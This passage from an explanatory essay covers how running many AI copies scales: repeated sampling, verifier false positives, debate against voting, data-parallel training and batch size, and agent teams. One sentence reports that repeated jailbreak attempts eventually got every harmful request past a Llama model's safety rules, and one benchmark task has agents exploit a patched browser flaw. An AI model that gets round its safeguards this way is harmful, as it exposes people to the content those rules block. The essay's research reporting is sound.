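|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every further hundred attempts reduces the chance of failure to about 37% of what it was.

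Whole sets of problems improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that they could usually approximate coverage *c* by

*c* ≈ exp(*a*·*k*ᵇ),

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the data. The fit was rather poor for the Lean proofs. Once coverage is high, the formula means that the share of unsolved problems falls roughly as a power of *k*. The smaller Llama covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. A hundred times as many attempts therefore cut the unsolved share about elevenfold, from 17.1% to 1.6%.

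Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the failure rate can fall exponentially with repeated attempts on each problem, yet follow a power law when averaged over a set of problems. The easy problems are solved quickly, so the very hard ones make up more and more of what remains. Suppose that *p*, the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average chance that *k* attempts all fail is then the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1), a power law. On average, nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%.

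Real sets often have more problems near zero than this, which slows progress. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p* to the power β − 1, for some positive β, then −log *c* eventually falls like *k* to the power −β. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. If β is one half, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts, which is close to the MATH figures above. There is no power law without a cluster of nearly impossible problems. When researchers tried to trick one Llama model into breaking its safety rules, every harmful request eventually got through, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

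A laboratory that knows only a model's average success rate will therefore expect too much from extra copies. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the smaller Llama has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

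Further training can make this distribution worse. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This training can raise the success rate on a first attempt while lowering the coverage with 256 attempts, so improving a single copy may make a group of copies less capable.

### A correct answer that nobody can find

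Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. For the Lean proofs, a proof checker can find the correct attempt. For MATH, Brown and colleagues could compare the answers with a key, but someone with a new problem has no key, so they also tested ways of choosing an answer without one. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. A reward model, a second model trained to score answers, can pick the highest-scoring attempt or weight the votes.

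As the number of attempts grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best of these methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 attempts, the samples included a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, and the best method picked it for about 53.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes why voting stops improving as samples are added. With enough samples, a vote is right only on problems where the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among thousands of attempts is almost always wrong. If the model instead gave the correct answer 40% of the time and that wrong answer 30% of the time, the vote would almost always be right, even though most attempts would still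 be wrong.

A trained verifier does not necessarily close the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts on a hard set of problems raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the answers selected with the verifier's help rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

A better verifier should have sound reasoning to detect, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on the school word problems. More than 90% were sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved.

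### Verifiers that make mistakes

Software tests fall somewhere between a proof checker and a vote, because they run automatically but check a program only on certain inputs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could pass on one run and fail on another for the same program, though leaving those issues out hardly changed the results. Of the 122 programming contest problems, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

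Rejecting a correct program is usually a minor problem because the model can try again, but accepting a wrong one is worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that such false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve, however much computation is available.

Suppose the tests for the earlier problem with *p* = 1% pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, about 10 are correct, and about 50 of the other 990 also pass. About one in six of the 60 passing programs is therefore correct. A million attempts would produce about 60,000 passing programs, but still only about one in six would be correct.

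Iyengar gives the exact formula for someone who submits a passing program at random. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. After *N* attempts, the chance of having submitted a correct program is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second bracketed term is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The ratio *a*/*s* is the share of passing programs that are correct, and it does not depend on *N*.

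| Attempts | At least one is correct | The submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 17% |

Many attempts by a weak model therefore sometimes cannot replace one attempt by a strong one. If the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's programs that pass the verifier, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues looked for such cases in two sets of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct. Passing programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would be one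 remedy.

Stroebl and colleagues would have missed this if they had used the same tests to choose and grade the programs. Brown and colleagues did use the same tests for both on SWE-bench Lite, so the 56% may include patches that pass the tests without properly fixing the issue.

Wrong programs can also do damage. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a value of 1 and a false positive a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. In the example above, with a penalty of 1, the average submission is worth 1/6 − 5/6, or about −0.67, so it would be better not to try.

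The best number of attempts can also be small but above zero, because easy problems tend to produce a passing program early. Problems that need many attempts are harder, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share of false positives was higher for problems that had needed more samples. AI judges underestimated how often the verifier was wrong.

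Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Suppose an AI judge accepts a correct answer 80% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40% are plausible and fool a judge 70% of the time, while the rest never fool one. If half of all candidates are correct, then 74% of the answers one judge accepts are correct. A very large panel voting by majority accepts every correct answer but also every plausible wrong one, so only 71% of the answers it accepts are correct. Iyengar found that real AI judges had this problem on a set of mathematics questions but not on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

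Because the best mix of attempts, models and checks varies so much, Iyengar recommends measuring all the error rates on a small sample of problems with known answers. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

### Does it help if the copies talk?

Without a good verifier, the copies might check one another. Du, Li and colleagues tried this in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), using copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three copies first answered a question separately. Each then read the others' answers and reasoning and gave an updated answer.

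On 100 arithmetic problems, one copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On 100 school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Debate's four-point lead over voting on the word problems is within the margin of error, but its lead on arithmetic is less likely to be due to chance. Sometimes all the copies were wrong at first but eventually agreed on the correct answer, which a vote among their first answers could not have produced. At other times they confidently agreed on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues acknowledged that debate requires more computation than other methods.

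Later comparisons were less favourable to debate. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of debate on seven sets of questions, mostly with GPT-3.5, and found that none reliably beat voting and similar methods. The results depended heavily on the settings. In one system, an "angel" and a "devil" argue before a judge, and the devil's job is to disagree even when the angel is right. Telling the devil to agree 90% of the time turned the worst system into the best on a set of medical exam questions, but Smit and colleagues chose the 90% figure using a subset of the same questions. More disagreement worked better on arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead, so a user with a new kind of question would not know which setting to choose.

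Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of debate between them. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote on the first answers with the outcome after two, three or five rounds of debate. They also varied which copies' answers each copy could read.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
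|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote won even though it used less computation than the debates, which all began with the same kind of first answers and then continued. Most of its lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate with the best average was right 76% of the time. Without arithmetic, the two are level for Qwen, but the vote is still ahead for Llama.

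Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which an agent's belief can be compared to an urn of balls. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, six of them marked with the correct answer, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. The agent reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a ball marked with each answer. On average three of the five are correct, which makes nine correct balls out of fifteen, or 60% again. Any one debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but its expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. Voting, by contrast, turns a small lead for the correct answer into a large one.

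The weak point of this argument is that the agents in the model count answers and ignore reasons. People hope that in a debate correct arguments persuade more often than wrong ones, which should raise the average belief in the correct answer. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so these small models apparently got little from one another's reasons. Average accuracy rose to more than 82% when Choi and colleagues used the known answers to lock in each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which amounts to giving the debate a perfect verifier. A more realistic version, in which agents sometimes adopted the majority's answer, did better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than the plain vote.

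Studies from 2026 mostly agree that voting does at least as well as debate, and several give both methods the same budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes 980 equal-budget comparisons of the two. Voting did as well or better in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest when the budget was tight, because debating agents had to use part of it to read each other's answers, and it nearly disappeared when the budget was generous. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat a single model by 3 to 7 points on three benchmarks. Voting over nine independent samples did at least as well, and nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange.

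Debate can even make answers less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate among identical copies with copies that revise their own answers alone. In the worst case, on a hard set of word problems, debate was right 20.7% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a single unrevised answer and 48.3% for revision alone.

Some results favor debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a debate system using different models that reached 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% for a simple vote. These percentages are consistent with the 198-question version of the test, which would make the difference three questions. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute debate's failures to the agents' incentives. Agents told to win mislead one another, and agents told to agree drop useful objections too early. When the agents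 were instead told to be informative and truthful, they found errors better than in earlier kinds of debate.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most researchers use much the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides the final answer. They had adopted it by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. Debate's poor results come largely from tests of this design, so better designs may exist.

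Voting also requires answers that a program can count. For instance, a program could take a majority vote on particular numbers or conclusions in the 150 market reports from Gao and Xiao's agents, but not on the reports as a whole. Choi and colleagues also tried debate on news summaries, which have no answers to count, and the best agent's summary scored about the same after three rounds as after one. The agents in all these experiments exchanged complete answers to short questions, whereas the Polymath participants mostly exchanged unfinished ideas that others could develop.

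## Copies that learn into shared weights

Unlike repeated sampling and debate, training changes a model's weights. During training, many copies can process different data at once and combine what they learn in shared weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics and a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this gives digital minds an enormous advantage over people.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, starts from the fact that exactly the same model can run on different machines, so a weight change that helps on one machine helps on all of them. Thousands of identical digital agents could therefore look at thousands of datasets and average their weight changes. People can't share learning this way, because each person's connection strengths suit that person's own neurons and would be useless in another brain. In education,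 which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process", a teacher has to put what she knows into words, and her pupil has to adjust his own brain until he can produce something similar.

He often compares how fast people and models share information. In an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people communicate at about 10 bits a second. He said copies of a model share "trillions of bits a second", which makes them "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

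The human figure is reasonable. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) gives the same ten bits a second for conversation and for tasks such as solving a Rubik's cube. The figure for copies varies a lot. The abstract of Hinton's lecture two weeks earlier, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives "millions of times". In a talk in Hobart, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he compared a billion bits per exchange with 100 bits per sentence, a factor of ten million. A trillion bits a second against ten would be a factor of a hundred billion. These numbers are illustrations rather than measurements.

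They also rest on a generous way of counting. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton saying on a podcast that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, or one bit per weight. But if one copy reads a page of 25 sentences, which is about 2,500 bits by his estimate, any other copy with the same weights could read that page and calculate the same trillion changes. The changes therefore contain hardly any information that the page does not. Sharing them saves the other copies the work of reading, which is still a great deal when there are thousands of pages. And a human sentence can be worth far more than its 100 bits if it sums up a year of experiments.

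The copies also have to send their changes over a network. If each change is a 16-bit number, a trillion of them take up two terabytes. Sending them takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link and more than four hours over a one-gigabit office connection. Hinton's speeds are realistic for machines in one data centre, but not for copies scattered across the internet.

### Same weights, different data

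Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For each weight, a computer can calculate how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these values is the gradient. Each training step uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The examples used in one step are called a batch.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe a very common way to divide this work among machines, known as data parallelism. A step goes as follows:

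1. Every machine starts with the same weights.
2. Each machine takes a different part of the batch and calculates the gradient for its own examples.
3. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every machine makes the same averaged change, so all of them have identical weights again.

Suppose four copies share a weight of 2.4 and, from their own examples, compute changes of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The average change is +0.1, so every copy moves to 2.5, including the one that computed a decrease. Averaging the changed weights (2.7, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.5) gives the same result in this simple case, which is why Hinton can speak of averaging either the changes or the weights.

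One machine that worked through all four parts before updating its weights would also arrive at 2.5, but it would take longer. The four copies are in effect one learner that processes data faster. Unlike four researchers, who can hold different opinions, the copies cannot stay different for long, because averaging removes any differences between them at every step.

### Where more copies stop helping

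A batch gives an estimate of the true gradient, which is the gradient over all possible data. In a small batch, chance differences between the examples outweigh what they have in common, so doubling the batch makes a step almost twice as useful. In a very large batch, the estimate is already nearly exact, so doubling the batch again mostly wastes computation.

McCandlish and colleagues call the turning point the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A training step with a batch of this size makes half as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch.

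For a whole training run, let S be the number of steps needed to reach a certain level of performance and E the number of examples. Each has a smallest possible value, S_min and E_min, but no run can achieve both. McCandlish and colleagues derive the trade-off

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

and define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min. A run with a fixed batch size B uses E = B × S examples. Substituting this into the trade-off gives

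S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit).

Suppose that S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, so that B_crit is 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 (11 × minimum) | 11 million (1.1 × minimum) |
| 1,000 | 20,000 (2 ×) | 20 million (2 ×) |
| 10,000 | 11,000 (1.1 ×) | 110 million (11 ×) |
| 100,000 | 10,100 (1.01 ×) | 1.01 billion (101 ×) |

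If each copy handles one example per step, going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 shortens the run by 45% and takes five and a half times as much computation. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 shortens it by another 8% and takes about nine times as much computation.

The formula for steps has the same form as Amdahl's law. S_min is a serial part that no number of copies can shorten, and the rest is inversely proportional to the batch size. Amdahl's law assumes that extra processors share a fixed amount of work, but in the formula for examples, extra copies increase the total work because their examples mostly repeat information already in the other copies' examples.

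McCandlish and colleagues admit to "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation, such as that every step has the best possible size, but the trade-off curve closely matched most of their training runs. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten, which was still useful because the critical batch size differed so much between tasks. It was about 20 for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, and it typically grew tenfold or more during a run. It grows because almost any example is enough to tell how to change the model early in training, while the errors that remain later are subtler and it takes more examples to find a reliable direction.

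### Tens of thousands of games at once

The largest batches at the time came from OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. McCandlish and colleagues report batches of over a million timesteps, drawn from tens of thousands of parallel games. A move that worked well in one game changed the weights, so after the update the system played differently in all the others. Human players would have had to watch one another's games or talk about them to share what they had learned.

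The noise scale was at least 10 million for the full game and lower for a version with one hero on each side and a restricted part of the map. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that it was higher in the full game because the situations were more varied. They did not measure the full game's critical batch size directly because the runs would have taken too much compute. They also expected more noise in tasks with rare rewards or long delays before the outcome is known.

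Research has both of these features. If the pattern holds there, a laboratory that trains a model on research could usefully pool the experience of a very large number of copies. But pooling would help because the noise scale is large, which means that a single attempt reveals little about how to do better next time. The laboratory would therefore also need a great many attempts.

### Newer measurements

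In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They took versions of a model saved at different points in its training and continued training each one several times with different batch sizes. After another 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch size that had left the loss almost unchanged.

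That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or nearly 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, starting with small batches and twice doubling their size as the limit rose. This took 43% fewer steps than the original run and gave a slightly lower loss.

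Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude for both models, so it is not a safe guide for today's language models. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. They looked for the largest batch that does no noticeable harm, whereas a run at McCandlish's critical batch size already needs twice the minimum number of examples.

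More training data allows larger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier experiments that puts the critical batch size, in tokens, at 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the total number of training tokens. The rule gives about 1.1 million tokens for a run of 10 billion and 3.4 million for a run of 100 billion. Ten times as much data therefore allows a batch about three times as large, so the number of sequential steps also more than triples.

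### Merging copies that have grown apart

Data-parallel copies never drift far apart, because they average so often. Averaging two copies only after weeks of separate training may give a poor result.

For example, two copies might train the same weight, *w*, on different data. The first copy's data give a loss of 4.5*w*², which is lowest at 0 and rises steeply. The second copy's data give 0.5(*w* − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and rises gently. If the copies average their gradients at every step, they settle at *w* = 1, where the two losses add up to 45. If they train separately, they end at 0 and 10, and the average of 5 has a total loss of 125. Keeping only the first copy would give a total of 50. Averaging the finished weights does worse because it ignores how strongly each copy's data supported its final value.

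Networks with many weights can also arrange the same knowledge differently. For example, a tiny network can return whatever number it receives by using one internal unit for positive numbers and another for negative ones. A second network can do the same with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks pairs every weight of 1 with a weight of −1, so the merged network returns zero for every input. This is mainly a risk for networks that started from different random weights. Copies of one trained model start with the same arrangement, and averaging them often works if they have trained apart only briefly.

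When weights do not match, developers can combine the models' outputs. The averaged predictions of many separately trained networks are usually better than those of one, but running them all for every user may take too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained a single network to imitate the group. They used this method, called distillation, to improve the speech recognition of a widely used commercial system.

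Distillation closely resembles Hinton's account of human education, since the student learns by imitating outputs. A network is a more informative teacher than a person because it can give a probability for every possible answer. But the student network still needs its own training run, so copies that have drifted apart lose much of the advantage Hinton describes.

### What working agents share

Today's research agents normally run with fixed weights. A developer can later train a new version on their reports or on the full record of what they did, but the lessons reach other copies only with the next release, and the project that produced them may be over by then.

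Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it, would remove this delay but create new problems. Training on a narrow stretch of recent work can damage older skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers would have to keep testing the model for safety as its weights changed. Every update would also invalidate the stored results that let a fork skip its reading.

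The hardest problem is deciding what the model should learn. In ordinary training, the model's output can be checked against the next word of a text or the result of a game. Most research findings have no such check. If a false conclusion enters the weights, it affects every copy at once, and no one can look up its source. A false claim in a shared file at least stays visible, so another agent can test and delete it.

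Text is better than training for sharing a single fact. An agent that finds a faulty column in the data can warn the others in one line, and they can act on the warning as soon as they read it. Training is better for skills that are hard to write down, such as a sense of which proof strategies tend to fail. That pattern may be slight and show up only across thousands of attempts. Agents on a joint project can share facts through forums and logs, but for these skills they depend on whatever the developer's last training run put into the weights.

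## One hundred agents as individuals, small teams or one team

Agents working on a problem for hours produce many things along the way that other agents could use, such as a faster program, a proved lemma or a note about a failed idea. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Junlin Wang, Haozhe Chen and colleagues tested whether 100 such agents do best as individuals, as ten teams of ten or as one team. In each case a verifier scored the solutions, and only the best one counted.

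### Twelve tasks

Wang and colleagues chose 12 tasks from six benchmarks. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Each had 12 hours to improve its solution, or six on the browser task. On most tasks, agents could submit attempts for scoring while working. Teammates worked in separate sandboxes but shared a forum, and they had no assigned roles or manager. A team's score was the best verified score of any member.

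The researchers ran about 100 individuals and about ten teams of ten on every task. To estimate the result for a smaller budget, they took the best score from every possible subset of runs of that size and averaged those scores. For example, if five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, one run scores 5.4 on average and the better of two scores 7.1. All five runs form only one subset, with a best score of 9. Similarly, the results for 100 agents are essentially the best score from one set of individuals and the best from one set of teams, so one lucky run can change them a good deal.

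| Task | What the agents do | Best of 100 individuals | Best of ten teams | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabic Gravity Inversion | Infer underground structure from gravity data | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% |
| Borden Source Inversion | Locate a source of groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% |
| Graph Node Classification | Train a classifier for the nodes of a network | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% |
| Ad Placement Optimization | Arrange rectangles on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% |
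| Carleson Formalization | Fill in missing Lean proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% |
| MoE Load Balance | Spread parts of an AI model over processors | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9% |
| Active Learning | Choose which data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 | −2% |
| Browser Exploit | Exploit a known, patched flaw | 6.00 | 7.00 | +17% |
| KDA Chunk Forward | Speed up a GPU program | 11.83 | 16.54 | +40% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode | Speed up a GPU program | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% |
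| SwinMLP BF16 | Speed up a GPU program | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32% |
| Multiscale Cantilever | Design a stiff beam | 11.50 | 11.70 | +2% |

The teams outscored the individuals on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Much of that average comes from Carleson Formalization, where they almost tripled the individuals' score. The average gain on the other 11 tasks is 12%, which is still a lot for a change that adds no agents or hours. It may add computation, though, because team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as individuals, depending on the task.

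Both losses were small. On Kimi-Linear Decode, almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so the agents had little to share. On Active Learning, individuals were ahead by 0.01 points.

A laboratory with ten agents has less reason to form a team. A single team of ten beat the best of ten individuals by 10% on average, but the average falls to about 3% without Carleson Formalization. The team lost on four tasks. On two of them, Borden Source Inversion and MoE Load Balance, team results varied so much that one team could easily do badly, although the best of five or ten teams beat the individuals.

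The benefit also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and some were much easier for this model. Teams led at every budget on three tasks and tied with individuals on three others. On the browser task, individuals led until both groups reached the maximum score. On Carleson Formalization, where Qwen's teams had gained by far the most, DeepSeek's individuals scored about one point higher than its teams at every budget.

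Cheap copies working in teams can compete with expensive ones. Qwen teams that together cost as much as five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a better result than those runs on four of eight tasks. On Carleson Formalization, for example, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0 and the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 47.9, even though one GPT-5.6 Sol agent usually beat one Qwen team.

### One team of 100

The researchers tried larger teams on only four tasks, because all the members have to run at once. A team of 100 on KDA Chunk Forward needed 100 GPUs to test its programs and another 40 to run the model, all for 12 hours.

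Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 individuals. Scores also fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 members. Ten was the best team size for 100 agents on three tasks. On Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 did better, and both reached the maximum score of 100.

These figures come from very few runs. The researchers ran two teams of 64 and two teams of 100 on each task, and had only one graded run of 100 on KDA Chunk Forward. Some results for smaller teams also look irregular. On Graph Node Classification, twenty teams of five scored 77.6, lower than both the 100 individuals and the ten teams of ten. This seems more likely to be chance than a weakness specific to teams of five. I therefore trust the comparison between individuals and teams of ten more than any claim about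 the exact best size.

The larger teams also used a slightly different forum. A team of 64 or 100 writes thousands of posts, so the index listed only the newest 100 titles and any posts the reader had not opened. Smaller teams could see everything. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the forum handled a long list.

### Average and spread

A single large team has another disadvantage, which a short calculation can show. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any score is then μ + σZ, where Z comes from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score has the highest Z, so for *N* independent samples

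expected best = μ + σ·*a*_N,

where *a*_N is the average value of the largest of *N* standard draws.

To find *a*_N, let Φ(*z*) be the chance that one draw is below *z*. The largest draw is below *z* only if all *N* are, which has probability Φ(*z*)ᴺ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging *z* over that density gives

*a*_N = *N* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*z*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all *z*. A computer can evaluate this.

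| Samples, *N* | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*_N | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

The values rise slowly because very high scores are rare on a bell curve. For large *N*, *a*_N grows roughly like √(2 ln *N*), though this is still too high at *N* = 100, where it gives 3.03. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises the expected best by only about one standard deviation.

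On Graph Node Classification, individuals averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives

100 individuals: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1.

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. Picking the best of 100 individuals adds 29.6 points to their average, while picking the best of ten teams adds 13.1. The teams gain 16.5 points less from selection, but their average is 26.9 points higher.

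For one team of 100, *N* is 1 and *a*_N is 0 because there is no second team to choose from. Its expected score is therefore its average, which would have to be 92.1 to match the prediction for ten teams of ten.

The formula correctly predicts whether teams or individuals win at 100 agents on nine of the 12 tasks. It wrongly predicts a win for individuals on Dabic Gravity Inversion, Ad Placement Optimization and Multiscale Cantilever. For the best of 100 individuals on Ad Placement Optimization, it gives 62.0 + 17.9 × 2.51 = 106.9, on a scale that stops at 100. The best individual scored 77.3. Many runs failed badly, which made the standard deviation large, and a bell curve treats very high scores as just as likely as very low ones.

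The formula can also pick the right winner but badly misjudge the size of the gain. On KDA Chunk Forward, individuals' scores clustered just below a ceiling of 12, whereas a bell curve has no ceiling. The formula predicted that teams would gain 0.8%, but they gained 40%.

Wang and colleagues found that the teams' lead grew with the budget up to 100 agents, but the formula does not imply that the lead will keep growing. Teams' scores varied less than individuals' on eight of the 12 tasks. On such tasks, a large enough budget would favour individuals if their scores followed a bell curve with no ceiling.

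### Passing on unfinished work

The calculation takes the teams' higher average as given. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) explains where that advantage might come from. Suppose a task needs two improvements, one after the other. Agent A would take one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B would take four hours and then two. Each would need six hours alone. If A gives B the first improvement as soon as it is ready, they finish in three hours.

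For *k* agents and *m* improvements, let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for improvement *j*. Without communication, the task takes as long as the fastest agent needs for the whole sequence. With it, each improvement takes only as long as the fastest agent needs for that step:

T_alone = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ

T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

T_team is never longer than the time the fastest separate agent needs, if sharing takes no time and the agents keep searching independently after each step. If a single agent takes one day on average to make each improvement, with random (exponential) waiting times, a team of *k* agents needs *m*/*k* days on average to make *m* improvements. A team of five then makes ten improvements in two days on average, while the fastest of five separate agents needs about 6.6 days.

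The advantage shrinks if agents follow one another. Park and colleagues describe this as *k* agents behaving like only *g* independent groups, which raises the team's time to *m*/*g* days. If the five agents form two groups, they need five days. If they all search the same way, they need ten days and would have done better to work alone.

Sharing also doesn't help when *m* is 1, because there is no intermediate progress to pass on. It helps little if the agents cannot tell which intermediate results are good. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that the official scorer checks only at the end, two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4%. With so few trials, this only suggests that communication did not help much.

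Park and colleagues found large benefits from teamwork on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The games have several levels, so a player can see when it has made progress. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve too many of the games for a useful comparison. Teams of three completed 4.6% of their games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three individuals. Teams of five completed 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five individuals. It would have taken 13 individuals to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five.

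Those multiples depend on a few games. Across all their trials, teams of five completed only four of the 25 games. They completed one of these, LP85, in 65% of trials, while all 64 individual attempts at it failed. Individuals were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, and on two games, five agents sharing one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent.

A packing problem shows more clearly how work passes between agents. Three Sonnet agents had three hours to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested in a message that each piece should go where it touches the most occupied squares, but its own program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from that message alone and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. The third agent then also counted contact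 with the sides of the rectangle. The best of 20 such teams filled 94.5% of the space on average, while the best of 60 individuals filled 88.3%.

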